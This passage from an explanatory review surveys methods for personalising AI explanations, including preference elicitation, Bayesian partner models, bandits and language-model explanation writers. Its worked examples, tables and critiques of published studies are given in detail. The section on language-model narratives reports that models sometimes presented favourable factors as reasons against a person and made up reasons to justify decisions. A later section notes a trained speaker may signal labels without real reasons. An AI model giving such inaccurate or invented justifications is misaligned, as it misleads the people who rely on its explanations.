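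where ε is the smallest gap in utility that the program allows between neighbours. Ten ranked rules give nine inequalities of this kind. Because the unknowns appear only in weighted sums, the program can solve the problem by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under such constraints. It looks for the weights that make ε as large as possible, so that small changes in the weights do not disturb the user's order. In the example ε is about 0.04.

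Many other sets of weights reproduce the ranking, since nine inequalities only loosely constrain twelve weights. The second version of the method explores them by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one set of weights that fits the ranking, picks a random direction, moves along that line to a random point that still fits, and repeats. After collecting 10,000 sets, it averages them.

Greco and colleagues compared the two versions using simulated users on two datasets about customers leaving a company and one about credit risk. The average of the samples generally reproduced the user's full ranking slightly better. The weights with the largest margin placed more unranked rules above everything the user had ranked, for example an average of 5.37 rules against 4.60 in the telecom data. The researchers recommend asking users to rank about 7 to 12 rules, because longer rankings improve accuracy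 but take more effort.

### Right rules, wrong reasons

In the tumour example, the largest-margin weights worked well for choosing rules. The five rules they scored highest were the simulated user's true top five, and two of these, including the user's favourite, were not among the ten the user had ranked. But the weights describe this user poorly.

| What the weight applies to | True weight | Learned weight |
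|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of cell size | 0.153 | 0.227 |
| Normal nucleoli | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Uniformity of cell shape | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Support | 0.114 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 0.003 | 0.180 |
| Complexity (a penalty) | 0.157 | 0 |

The user cared about support and hardly at all about confirmation, but the program learned the reverse. It also missed the user's largest weight, the penalty for complexity. Across all twelve weights, the rank correlation between true and learned values is only 0.30. The paper still calls the alignment substantial, but its description quotes the learned weights for nucleoli and cell shape as if they were the true ones.

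Greco and colleagues explain that support and confirmation are often strongly correlated, so one can stand in for the other. In this example the two are proportional, with every rule's confirmation about 1.55 times its support. The rules have no exceptions, meaning their conditions never occur among malignant cases, so confirmation equals support divided by the share of benign cases. No ranking of these rules could reveal whether the user cares about support or confirmation. The ranking also contained little information about complexity, since 12 of the 15 rules have three conditions and the other three have two.

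The mix-up does little harm when the system is only ordering these 15 rules. It would matter if the system showed users their profile and asked them to correct it, or if it applied the weights to rules with exceptions, where support and confirmation can differ. Predicting someone's choices accurately doesn't show that the system has learned the reasons for them.

The paper also understates how well its method did. It reports a rank correlation of 0.4095 between the learned and true orders of the rules. This measure, Kendall's tau, takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Fifteen rules make 105 pairs. The two printed rankings differ only by three swaps of neighbours (rules 3 and 11, 4 and 10, and 8 and 13), so the correlation is (102 − 3)/105, or about 0.94. Correlating the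 two lists of rule numbers, as though the numbers were quantities rather than labels, gives exactly the published figure. This is probably how the error arose, but the paper does not show whether it also affected the larger experiments.

### Learning one answer at a time

Greco and colleagues collect a ranking before computing anything from it. Other methods update the weights after every answer and use the new weights to decide what to ask next. In *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017) introduced one such method, the Choice Perceptron, and tested it on tasks such as configuring a computer and planning a trip. It does not need a list of all the options, because it constructs the ones it shows.

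*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to explanations of Sudoku, where every row, column and three-by-three block must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. An explanation step shows why a cell must hold a certain digit, using facts (cells already filled in) and constraints (the rule for a particular row, column or block). The same digit often has several valid explanations.

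One of the paper's examples has two explanations for why a cell must be a 6. The first uses eight facts and one constraint: the other eight cells in the block are full, and only 6 is missing. The second uses four facts and three constraints, and the reader has to combine a row with two other blocks. The second has fewer elements, seven against nine, but Foschini and colleagues consider the first easier to understand.

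Their utility function measures cost, so lower scores are better. After each choice, the Choice Perceptron changes the weights as follows:

new w = old w + η(φ(rejected) − φ(chosen))

The learning rate η sets the size of the change. The system uses twelve features for Sudoku, but one update is easy to do by hand with only two, the number of facts and the number of constraints.

1. Start with weights of (1, 1). The first explanation costs 8 + 1 = 9 and the second 4 + 3 = 7, so the system predicts that the person will prefer the second.
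2. The person chooses the first. Rejected minus chosen is (4 − 8, 3 − 1) = (−4, 2).
3. With η = 0.2, the weights change by (−0.8, 0.4), to (0.2, 1.4).
4. The first explanation now costs 1.6 + 1.4 = 3.0 and the second 0.8 + 4.2 = 5.0, so the prediction has flipped.

After one answer, the system penalises a constraint seven times as heavily as a fact. A single choice is weak evidence for such a large difference, and a mistaken click would have had just as much influence. With η = 0.3, the weight on facts would have fallen to −0.2, and the system would have begun to favour explanations with more facts. Features with large values move their weights furthest, so the version that worked best on average in the paper's tests divides each feature by the larger of its two values in the current pair.

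Dragone and colleagues prove that the method improves with use if the person is more likely to choose options with higher utility, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Regret is the difference in true utility between the best possible option and the best one shown. If the questions remain informative, the upper bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes four times as many questions.

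### Choosing what to ask

Each question takes the person time, so the system should ask about pairs where it cannot predict the person's choice. The Choice Perceptron first picks the explanation that scores highest under the current weights, then looks for a second that also scores well but differs from the first. The importance of this difference is 1/t at question t, so it falls from 100% at the first question to 10% at the tenth and 2% at the fiftieth.

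Foschini and colleagues found that this produces poor questions after the first few. The second option was often no better than the first on any feature and worse on some, so the answer was obvious. Their method, MACHOP (Multi-Armed Choice Perceptron), makes two changes to how it picks the second option.

The first is a requirement that the second option beat the first on at least one feature, so that every question involves a trade-off. The other change concerns which differences to look for. MACHOP gives each feature a priority:

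priority = q + 2√(ln Q / N)

Q is the number of questions asked so far, N is the number of those in which the options differed on this feature, and q is the share of those N in which the person chose the option that did better on it. The first term favours features that seem important, and the second favours features that the system has rarely tested. After 20 questions, a feature that differed in 15 pairs and was better in the chosen option 12 times has a priority of 0.8 + 0.89 = 1.69. A feature that differed in two pairs and was better in the chosen option once has a priority of 0.5 + 2.45 = 2.95. MACHOP would put more emphasis on the second feature, since two answers give little evidence about it. Foschini and colleagues adapted the formula from bandit algorithms.

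### Results with people

Thirty people answered up to 50 questions for each of the two methods. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, they went through the 56 steps of a new puzzle and chose between the explanation the method had learned to select and the smallest one, which uses the fewest facts and constraints. They could also say they had no preference.

| Questions answered | Chose MACHOP's explanation | Chose the smallest instead | Chose the Choice Perceptron's explanation | Chose the smallest instead |
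|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

After 30 questions, people preferred MACHOP's explanations to the smallest ones in 70.7% of cases, against 44.8% for the older Choice Perceptron. Participants did not compare the two methods directly. Twenty more questions barely improved MACHOP's results and made the Choice Perceptron's worse. Foschini and colleagues suspect that the Choice Perceptron had settled too early on an estimate of people's preferences.

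After ten questions, both methods did worse than showing the smallest explanation, which requires no learning. A system that adapts after a handful of answers may therefore give people worse explanations than a sensible default would, so it should keep the default until it has enough answers. After 30 questions, individual participants preferred MACHOP's explanation on anywhere from 30% to 91% of steps.

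The study shows that the method can learn to produce explanations people like, but not how much their preferences differ. If nearly everyone prefers one full block to a combination of three constraints, a single set of weights learned from all 30 participants might have worked as well as individual weights. The smallest explanation is a weak baseline for testing whether individual weights help. Participants also reported only which explanation they preferred, so the results do not show whether they understood the learned explanations better or became better at Sudoku.

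Each participant spent 45 to 90 minutes judging around 400 pairs, including those in the evaluation. A loan officer could spread 30 comparisons over a week, but Ruth would have to answer more questions about explanations than there are facts in her file.

### Tests on simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, so most evidence for these methods comes from simulated users. A simulated user is a program that answers the system's questions using preference weights hidden from the system. The designer then checks how closely the system recovers those weights. Designers can run thousands of trials this way and compare the results with the true weights, which are never known in experiments with people.

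The weakness of testing with simulated users is that they normally follow the formula the learning method assumes. In PREF-XAI, the simulated user scores rules with the same additive function as the learner, uses the same features, and never makes a mistake. Success there shows that linear programming can recover preferences of this form from a short ranking, but not that people have such preferences. Greco and colleagues leave studies with people to future work. Their linear program also needs weights that reproduce the ranking exactly, so it may have no solution if a person ranks two rules inconsistently. This problem never arises with an error-free simulated user.

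Adding random errors to simulated users' choices helps only in part. *AlignXAI*, a student poster by Amare from the University of Tartu, describes a system that ranks 18 candidate explanations produced by LIME and three other methods. Its simulated users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they sometimes pick the option they like less. But their utility is again a weighted sum of quality measures that the learner also receives. The poster concludes that a small amount of feedback is enough, because most of the improvement comes within 10 to 20 comparisons. That figure is per training case, however, so a person who went through 20 cases would make 200 to 400 comparisons.

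Foschini and colleagues made their simulated users more realistic by letting them express indifference and give the wrong answer 10% of the time. In these tests, MACHOP reduced regret by about 80% compared with the Choice Perceptron. People in the later study also favoured MACHOP, so the simulation had identified the better method. Unlike people, however, the simulated users sometimes preferred complicated explanations because their weights were random. Such explanations take a long time to compute, and the system produced its questions up to ten times faster with real participants. A harder test would give simulated users preferences that the learner cannot represent, such as the absolute limits that Choudhury and colleagues found.

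All these methods also treat a person's weights as constant. Dragone and colleagues assume a fixed utility function, and Foschini and colleagues assume that one set of weights holds for every puzzle. But someone who solves Sudokus for an hour may well come to prefer different explanations, and the officer's preferences may change as she gets to know the lending model. The Choice Perceptron is poorly suited to detecting such a change because it puts less and less emphasis on showing her anything different.

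## Tracking a person whose knowledge and needs change

A profile that was accurate when the system built it can be wrong a few months later. After several hundred files, the loan officer knows that the model stops counting months since the last missed payment at 24, so repeating this in explanations wastes her time. Late in the afternoon she is tired and wants shorter explanations. If she has to defend a refusal to a complaints panel, she needs details that she normally skips. When she returns from six months' leave, she may have forgotten some of what she knew.

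A person's knowledge and needs change at different speeds, so a system cannot track both by using a single rate to give less weight to old observations. If it discards evidence quickly enough to detect that someone is tired one afternoon, it will have too little left to estimate how well they know the model.

Explanations also change what people know. Robrecht and Kopp (2023) point out in *SNAPE* that small pieces of information with plenty of rewording suit a beginner but become less appropriate as that person learns. A system therefore cannot plan a whole explanation in advance and has to revise its plan as the person reacts.

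### Revising a belief after each reaction

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the system distinguishes only experts from novices, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that the officer is an expert. It assumes that experts nod after 80% of explanations and novices after 40%. If she nods, the calculation is:

P(expert after a nod) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

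The top line is the probability that she is an expert and nods. The bottom line is the probability that she nods, whether she is an expert or a novice.

The system also assumes that experts respond with a clarifying question 20% of the time and novices 60%. If she asks one after the next explanation, 0.67 becomes the new starting point:

P(expert after a nod and a question) = (0.67 × 0.2) / (0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.6) = 0.40

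The question is stronger evidence than the nod because novices are three times as likely as experts to ask one, while experts are only twice as likely as novices to nod.

Suppose a new officer nods at everything because she doesn't want to look slow. Each nod doubles the system's estimated odds that she is an expert. The probability reaches 0.97 after five nods and 0.999 after ten, and she would then have to ask seven clarifying questions before the system considered her more likely to be a novice. The error comes from the assumption that novices nod only 40% of the time. She would nod whether or not she understood, so her nods contain no information about her expertise and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. More nods cannot reveal this mistake, so the system needs other evidence, such as her answer to a question about what the model would do if Ruth's debt payments fell by €100.

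A system that allows for people changing adds a step between reactions, which moves the probability back towards uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that the person has switched states since the last reaction, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.88. With this step, the polite officer's nods never raise the estimate above about 0.90, and two questions lower it to 0.32. The system corrects its mistake faster, but it still wrongly classifies her as an expert as long as she keeps nodding.

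### How SNAPE-PM works

*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a system that combines this kind of updating with a method for choosing what to say next. The system explains Quarto, a board game in which your opponent picks the piece you must place. Because it explains a fixed set of rules rather than an AI decision, it is easier to test whether people have understood.

The researchers call the profile a partner model. One part records how well the person seems to understand each fact about the game, and the other estimates four features of the person.

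| Feature | Evidence | What it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (prior knowledge of board games) | Positive reactions | Whether to compare Quarto with other games |
| Cognitive load (how much of the person's working memory is in use) | Typing more slowly and deleting more than this person usually does; low expertise | How many facts to present at once |
| Attentiveness (whether the person is taking in what the system says) | How often the person reacts | Whether to repeat a fact or give an example |
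| Cooperativeness (willingness to take an active part) | Typed questions and comments | How to interpret silence |

The system stores the probability that each feature is low, medium or high. It updates these probabilities with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities to each other and to their own earlier values. For example, a typed question is evidence of cooperativeness and also of attentiveness, since a person who asks about an explanation must have noticed it.

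One round goes as follows:

1. The user clicks a face to show a positive or negative reaction, types a question, or does nothing.
2. The system raises its estimate of how well the user understands the last fact if the reaction was positive, and lowers it if the reaction was negative.
3. The network updates the four features. Silence counts as evidence too.
4. From the new estimates, the system works out which moves are possible, how likely each is to succeed with this person, and how much each would add to the person's understanding.
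5. It simulates many possible sequences of moves, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, and picks the next move that leads to the best results.
6. It puts the move into words and waits for the next reaction.

Step 4 sets up a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices where each outcome depends on the current state and the action taken. The process is non-stationary, meaning the chances of success change as the partner model changes, so the system has to solve a new problem in every round.

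A move can introduce a fact, deepen one that the person has not yet grasped, or answer a question. To introduce a fact, the system chooses between a plain statement and a comparison, such as "In contrast to chess, you do not decide which figure to use next". It predicts the resulting level of understanding with two formulas:

plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5E/c)

comparison: 0.5 × (1 + E²/c)

E is the person's estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and c is the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3. For a simple fact and an expertise of 0.3, the formulas predict 0.575 for the statement and 0.545 for the comparison. With an expertise of 0.8, they predict 0.70 for the statement and 0.82 for the comparison. The comparison is better once expertise passes 0.5, however complex the fact is.

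Attentiveness has a similar role when the system deepens a fact. If attentiveness is 0.4, the system estimates a 70% chance that repetition will succeed and a 40% chance that an example will, so it mostly restates the fact in other words for a distracted person. Cognitive load limits how much the system puts in one message. With a load of 0.6, a message can contain two simple facts or one of medium difficulty.

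The designers fixed these formulas in advance, so a user's reactions can change the estimate of E but not the assumption that people with high expertise learn more from comparisons. The link between expertise and positive reactions, however, comes from an earlier study, in which people who rated their own expertise higher gave more positive feedback. But self-rated expertise may partly reflect confidence, and a confident beginner may click the smiling face as often as an expert. SNAPE-PM would then offer comparisons with games the beginner doesn't know, and seldom repeat anything. Comprehension questions could catch this error, but Robrecht and colleagues leave them for a later version.

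### Tests with simulated users

Robrecht and colleagues first tested SNAPE-PM on five simulated users, with 140 conversations each. Four of the users behaved consistently.

| Simulated user | Rounds without a reaction | Reactions that were positive | Average estimated expertise | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 90% | 0.79 | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 80% | 0.61 | 173 |
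| Harry | 40% | 30% | 0.47 | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 30% | 0.47 | 482 |

The system mostly introduced new facts to Hermione and Ron, and spent more of its time deepening old ones with Harry and Neville. It also used comparisons more than plain statements with all four, although the average expertise of Harry and Neville was below 0.5, the threshold at which comparisons should become more common than plain statements.

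The researchers meant Ron to be an expert on board games, but he reacted so rarely that his estimated expertise sometimes fell below 0.5. The same weakness is clearer in the results for Luna, the fifth simulated user, who changed her behaviour every 30 rounds. Her estimated expertise dropped quickly when she kept reacting often but her reactions turned negative, and it rose only very slowly when she was mostly silent and her few reactions turned positive. The system therefore corrects its estimates most slowly for quiet people, and real users are quieter than most of the simulated ones. In earlier human-agent studies, people seldom gave positive feedback, and they asked questions or commented far less than they do when another person is explaining.

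These tests show that SNAPE-PM treats different users differently, but they cannot show whether it explains well, because the simulated users reacted according to fixed probabilities regardless of what the system told them. Neville, for example, would have reacted negatively 70 per cent of the time even if every explanation had been perfect.

### Tests with people

The same group then ran an online study with 199 participants, reported in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026). Each participant learned Quarto from one of three versions:

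- The baseline stated each fact once and did not let participants react.
- The knowledge-adaptive version let participants react and tracked their understanding of each fact, but kept the four features at preset values.
- The fully adaptive version updated everything.

Participants then answered 32 questions about the rules and about situations in the game, which gave separate scores for general and deep understanding. The fully adaptive version led to higher scores than the baseline on both (p = 0.028 and p = 0.036). Scores for the knowledge-adaptive version fell between those for the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

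The study found no significant difference between the two adaptive versions, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that tracking the four features helps. Only one of them beat the baseline significantly, but two versions with nearly equal scores can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The paper also credits the fuller model with shortening the explanation, yet the two adaptive versions took almost the same number of turns on average, 146 and 147. The main sign that the four features changed the system's behaviour is that the fully adaptive version combined facts into one message slightly more often, in 6.5% of turns compared with 5.7%.

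A different problem affects the comparison with the baseline, which took 80 turns. Participants with the adaptive versions spent longer on the game and encountered many facts more than once. A fixed explanation of 146 turns, with the same repetitions and examples for everyone, might have worked as well, but the study did not include one.

Participants felt that the adaptive versions gave them more control, but they rated the baseline as more consistent. They also rated the baseline as slightly better structured and slightly more relevant than the fully adaptive version. Satisfaction and self-rated understanding did not differ significantly. The adaptive versions may have been rated less consistent partly because the system sometimes responded to a question by explaining something else. It did this when the person seemed to lack the background for a difficult answer, but it did not tell them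 why it had not answered their question.

An earlier experiment by this group, *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023), used a simpler partner model and also had three versions: non-interactive, interactive but not adaptive, and adaptive. According to the 2026 paper, both interactive versions improved general understanding, but only the adaptive one improved deep understanding. The 2026 paper calls the second version "statically adaptive", while the original abstract calls it non-adaptive. If the abstract is right, interaction alone was enough to improve general understanding, and adaptation helped only with deep understanding.

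The 2023 study concludes that whether to adapt depends on the goal of the explanation, the complexity of the subject and outside constraints such as available time. For the bank, this suggests that tracking may be worthwhile for an officer who has to predict how the model will behave in unusual cases, but unnecessary for an applicant who only needs to know which debt to pay off. The study also warns that adaptive conversations vary so much that they are hard to compare.

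### Learning which explanations work

SNAPE-PM depends on its designers' assumptions about which moves suit which people. A contextual bandit, which Schröppel and Förster used for image explanations, learns this from experience instead. In each round, it observes a context, makes a choice and receives a reward. For the loan officer, the context could include the type of file, the time of day and how long she has used the system. The choice is which explanation to show, and the reward is a number, such as her rating or a score for whether she decided correctly.

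The bandit receives a reward only for the explanation it showed, so it has to balance exploitation (choosing what has worked best so far) against exploration (trying options it has less data on). A system that never explores can reject a good option because of bad luck. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two items that users each click on 10% of the time. After ten showings each, their measured click rates will be equal in only 31% of cases. Each item also has a 35% chance of having received no clicks, and a system that relied on a measured rate of zero might never show that item again.

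Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021), in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations*, decide when to explore with a rule much like the formula that MACHOP uses to choose its questions. Their system, ExpLearn, picks the option with the highest value of

estimated reward + √β × uncertainty

where β controls how much the system explores. Suppose similar applicants have an estimated reward of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a counterfactual has 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.20. With β = 1, the totals are 0.75 and 0.80, so the officer sees the counterfactual because the system knows less about it. If β is 0.25, the totals are 0.725 and 0.70, and she sees the similar applicants.

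Every choice that falls short of the best option adds to the system's regret. If similar applicants are really worth 0.7 to the officer and the counterfactual is worth only 0.5, each counterfactual adds 0.2, and ten add 2.0. As with the Choice Perceptron, average regret provably shrinks over time under certain assumptions.

One of these assumptions is that the person always rewards explanations in the same way. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people's preferences can drift, but treat this as a separate problem. They tested ExpLearn on small coloured images and banknote data, and calculated rewards from known correct answers, so the experiments did not involve people whose preferences could change.

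The definition of a contextual bandit also doesn't fit people who learn. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a bandit's choices affect its rewards but not the contexts it will meet next. This is fairly accurate for advertisements, but an explanation that works changes the next context, because the officer now knows something new. A bandit can record that she has seen twenty counterfactuals and treat her as a new context, but it won't choose a harder explanation today to make tomorrow's easier. SNAPE-PM's decision process can plan ahead in this way.

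### What exploration costs

McInerney and colleagues developed their bandit for Spotify's home page, which arranges music into rows called shelves, each with an explanation of why its items appear there. The system, Bart, chooses items and explanations together. Trying every combination many times would take too long, so Bart uses a model that applies what it learns from one combination to similar ones. The model's inputs include the listener's region, age group and recent listening, and the time of day. The team tested Bart on past data and in a live experiment on the home page.

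Spotify's patent *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits* says that the system predicts satisfaction, and gives click-through rate and the probability of consumption as examples. But in their presentation, the researchers list as one of the system's limitations that it maximises a reward they defined, and ask whether this reward approximates user satisfaction.

A listener shown an unsuitable shelf loses a few seconds. In lending, the same method could lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the bank uses epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration rule in the Spotify presentation, which shows the best-rated option most of the time and picks one at random in a fixed share of cases. If that share is 10% and there are five forms of explanation, the officer sees the best-rated form 92% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. If she decides 6,600 files a year, 528 of them come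 with a lower-rated form. If she makes the wrong decision on 5% of files with the best-rated form and 8% of files with the others, exploration causes about 16 additional wrong decisions a year.

This leaves the applicants in those 528 files worse off, and later applicants benefit. A rule that favours uncertain options, like the one in ExpLearn, would also explore most with the people on whom the system has the least data. If the system explained refusals directly to applicants, Ruth would be one of those people, and she might never return to benefit from what it had learned. Exploration also has to continue after the system has plenty of data on someone, because it can detect changes in that person only by retesting old conclusions.

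ExpLearn raises a more serious concern because it chooses the prediction together with the explanation. In Behrens and colleagues' main example, a physician uses a classifier that returns a diagnosis and the symptoms that support it. If such a system explored, the physician might see a diagnosis partly because the system's estimate for it was uncertain. A safer design would let the bandit vary only the explanation, and only among explanations faithful to the same output.

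Moving the experiments to cases where little is at stake may not solve the problem, because the best explanation can depend on the stakes. An abstract in ACM RecSys' *Paper Session 1* reports on experiments in simulated and real dating platforms with 287 participants. When users had a lot to lose by accepting a match, explanations that considered both people worked better than explanations that considered only the recipient. When users had almost nothing to lose, they worked worse. A system that learned from low-stakes decisions would therefore have picked the less effective kind of explanation for high-stakes ones.

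Some later systems avoid live exploration. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online tutoring system that uses bandits to choose what help a student gets with a question. Its designers optimised the rules for these choices offline and mention learning through live experiments only as a possible extension. This lets people examine the rules before any student encounters them, but the rules can't reflect changes that occur after the data were collected.

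*RIE-Greedy* (2026) argues that a system can perform very competitively by always picking the option with the best estimate, without deliberate experiments. In its account, regularisation, a standard technique for keeping a model from fitting noise, already makes the system vary its choices. If this holds for explanations, an operator could avoid showing people explanations that the system rates as worse. But the argument concerns services that learn from many customers, and a system that follows a single loan officer has far less data to correct a wrong estimate.

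### Remembering disagreements

A system can also remember what a person has agreed with and disputed. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Finding Uncommon Ground* for household robots and other systems that people use repeatedly. They reason that non-experts usually ask for an explanation because the system did something they did not expect, so its reasoning must include a fact or rule that the person doesn't know or doesn't accept. The explanation should be about this fact or rule, which they call the uncommon ground.

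In one example, a robot puts a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. The robot had reasoned that the cake must stay cool, that it is too big for the fridge, and that the patio is cool today. An ordinary method might report only the last step of the reasoning, which is that the robot put the cake elsewhere because it needed a cool place and didn't fit in the fridge. But the owner already knows this. She expected to find the cake in the hallway because she thinks the patio is just as warm.

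The robot does not know what she expected, so it looks up how much support each of its reasons has from past interactions. For facts about the current situation, the model has three levels:

- Three stars mean that the user told the robot the fact.
- Two stars mean that the robot knows the user has observed it.
- One star means that it is a common fact which the user has gone along with before.

The user said the cake was for later, and she has been in the kitchen, so she knows how warm it is there. The robot has also previously moved food that did not fit in the fridge, and she did not object. Only the patio temperature has no stars, so the robot mentions it. Another owner might know it is cold outside but believe the cake fits in the fridge. For him, the size of the cake would lack support, so the robot would explain that instead.

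At the bank, the method would choose an explanation by its content. Suppose the officer has approved of how the model treats income and debt in dozens of files, but has twice objected to the weight it gives to a single missed payment. For Ruth's file, the system would start with the missed payment, the point on which the officer is most likely to disagree. A system that learned from the officer's ratings might instead leave out the missed payment because it annoys her.

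Spillner and colleagues present the model without a user study, so there is no evidence yet that it finds the right point more often than asking people what they expected. It also shares the nodding example's weakness of counting a lack of objection as support. An officer who has let a rule pass thirty times without objecting may never have noticed it. Forgetting causes the same error, since a fact she mentioned herself last year would keep its three stars after she had forgotten it. The researchers acknowledge that several facts may lack support at once, and that people may come to dispute something they once accepted.

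They also write that the method may not suit medical and legal settings, where explanations may need to be the same for everyone or cover the system's reasoning completely. The same could well be true of a loan refusal. The bank could still use the officer's past objections to decide which part of the explanation she reads first, as long as the rest stays on the page.

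## Writing the explanation to fit: language models and learned profiles

Most of the systems described so far choose an explanation rather than write one. PREF-XAI, for example, picks from rules that a data-mining program has already found. A language model can instead write a new explanation for each person, which fits that person much more closely but is much harder to check.

### Selecting and writing

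A system that selects from a list of candidate explanations can check each one before anyone reads it. For Ruth's refusal, a program can run each counterfactual through the lending model and discard any that falls short of 45 points. The operator can also keep the full list for an auditor. But if the officer asks why the model refused Ruth and approved a similar applicant last week, and no candidate answers that, the system can only show her the closest one.

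A language model can answer a person's question directly, in the terms they use, and skip what they already know. But each new text can contain new errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured such errors in texts that language models wrote about other models' decisions. Every language model stated at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset, but the two small ones got the direction of an input's influence right only 71 to 76% of the time. Of the errors in direction, 86% presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

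Suppose an applicant earns €3,200, pays €900 on debts and missed a payment ten months ago. The lending model gives him 38 points and refuses him, mainly because of his debts. He got four more points for his income than the average applicant does. A letter that blames the refusal on "your income of €3,200" states his income correctly but wrongly implies that it lowered his score, and he might look for a better-paid job when his debts are the main problem.

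The paper found two causes of the errors. The language model's expectations about the world sometimes overrode the data. It also sometimes distorted the facts to justify the decision, and it made up a reason when nothing in its input seemed to support one. The two most expensive models in the test made the fewest errors.

### A speaker who reasons about a listener

*Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that composes a new explanation for each case, but only from a fixed vocabulary of short claims, such as "yellow belly: yes". The system chooses claims using the rational speech act framework, a theory of language in which a speaker picks words by considering what a listener will infer from them.

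Suppose Bob is thinking of one of three friends. Ann has glasses and a hat, Ben has only glasses, and Carl has neither. Bob can say "glasses" or "hat", and Alice has to guess whom he means.

1. A literal listener considers only whether a word is true of each friend. "Glasses" leaves Ann and Ben equally likely, and "hat" leaves only Ann.
2. A pragmatic speaker picks each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would then guess correctly. For Ann, that chance is 1 with "hat" and 0.5 with "glasses", so he says "hat" two times out of three. For Ben, only "glasses" is true, so he always says it.
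3. A pragmatic listener reasons about this speaker. When Alice hears "glasses", she weighs a probability of 1 for Ben against one-third for Ann, so she guesses Ben with 75% confidence.

The speaker can also prefer some words to others, for instance because they are shorter or cover certain topics. A system can use this part of the theory to fit explanations to a person.

In the version for AI decisions, the listener sees the explanation but not the image, and has to guess what the classifier predicted. A good explanation gets a high value of

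score = fidelity + α × utility

Utility increases with the probability the listener assigns to the classifier's actual prediction, and α sets how much this matters. When α = 0, the speaker ignores the listener. Fidelity is the share of claims that are true of the image, except that a true claim about something absent counts as 0.4 in the main experiments. An explanation with four true claims about what is present, one true claim about what is absent and one false claim has a fidelity of 4.4/6, or about 0.73.

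Fidelity in this sense differs from faithfulness, because a claim can be true of the image without having influenced the classifier. A speaker with this objective might well mention Ruth's change of job, which is true and would help a listener guess that she was refused, but played no part in the refusal. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that their speaker can use such claims, and suggest restricting it in future to concepts shown to affect the classifier's predictions.

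### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for language models. The usual method until then was to fit a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the probabilities of the outputs directly. It minimises the loss

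L(S, S_ref) = −E[ log σ( β log (S(u⁺|w) / S_ref(u⁺|w)) − β log (S(u⁻|w) / S_ref(u⁻|w)) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- w is the case to explain, here an image.
- u⁺ is the preferred explanation and u⁻ the rejected one.
- S is the speaker in training, and S(u|w) is the probability that it produces explanation u for case w.
- S_ref is the reference speaker, a copy that stays fixed during the update.
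- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the training keeps S close to S_ref.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over all pairs in the training data.

At the start, S equals S_ref, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss for each pair is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose an update doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.6, the value Teneggi and colleagues used, the number inside σ becomes 0.6 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.83, and the loss falls to 0.36. The loss also falls if both explanations become less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

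Each round of training has four steps:

1. The speaker produces four explanations for each image, which make six pairs.
2. A program scores them with the formula above and marks the better one in each pair as preferred.
3. DPO updates the speaker, with the previous round's speaker as the reference.
4. The new speaker produces eight explanations for each image, and the listener learns to guess the classifier's predictions from them.

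In these experiments, the preferences in step 2 came from the formula. DPO is attractive because people could supply them instead, without anyone having to model how they think.

### Model listeners and human listeners

The main experiments used three sets of images, and all the listeners were neural networks. The percentages show how often a listener guessed the classifier's prediction from the explanation alone.

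| Images | Claims per explanation | Speaker ignores the listener | Speaker considers the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 6 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects (300 classes) | 12 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays (signs of lung opacity or not) | 4 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

On the X-rays, the speaker that accounted for the listener described the scans less accurately than the one that did not, yet its descriptions helped the listener guess the classifier's answers more accurately. The classifier was right on only 78% of the scans, so a listener that matched it almost perfectly also repeated its mistakes.

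A speaker and a listener that train together can also develop a code in which the explanation only signals the decision. On the bird images, the speaker's claims for a given species varied less from image to image than the actual annotations did, and Teneggi and colleagues suggest that the speaker may have learned one fixed explanation for each label. If a bank cited debts in every refusal and income in every approval, anyone could guess its decisions from its explanations without learning the reason for any of them.

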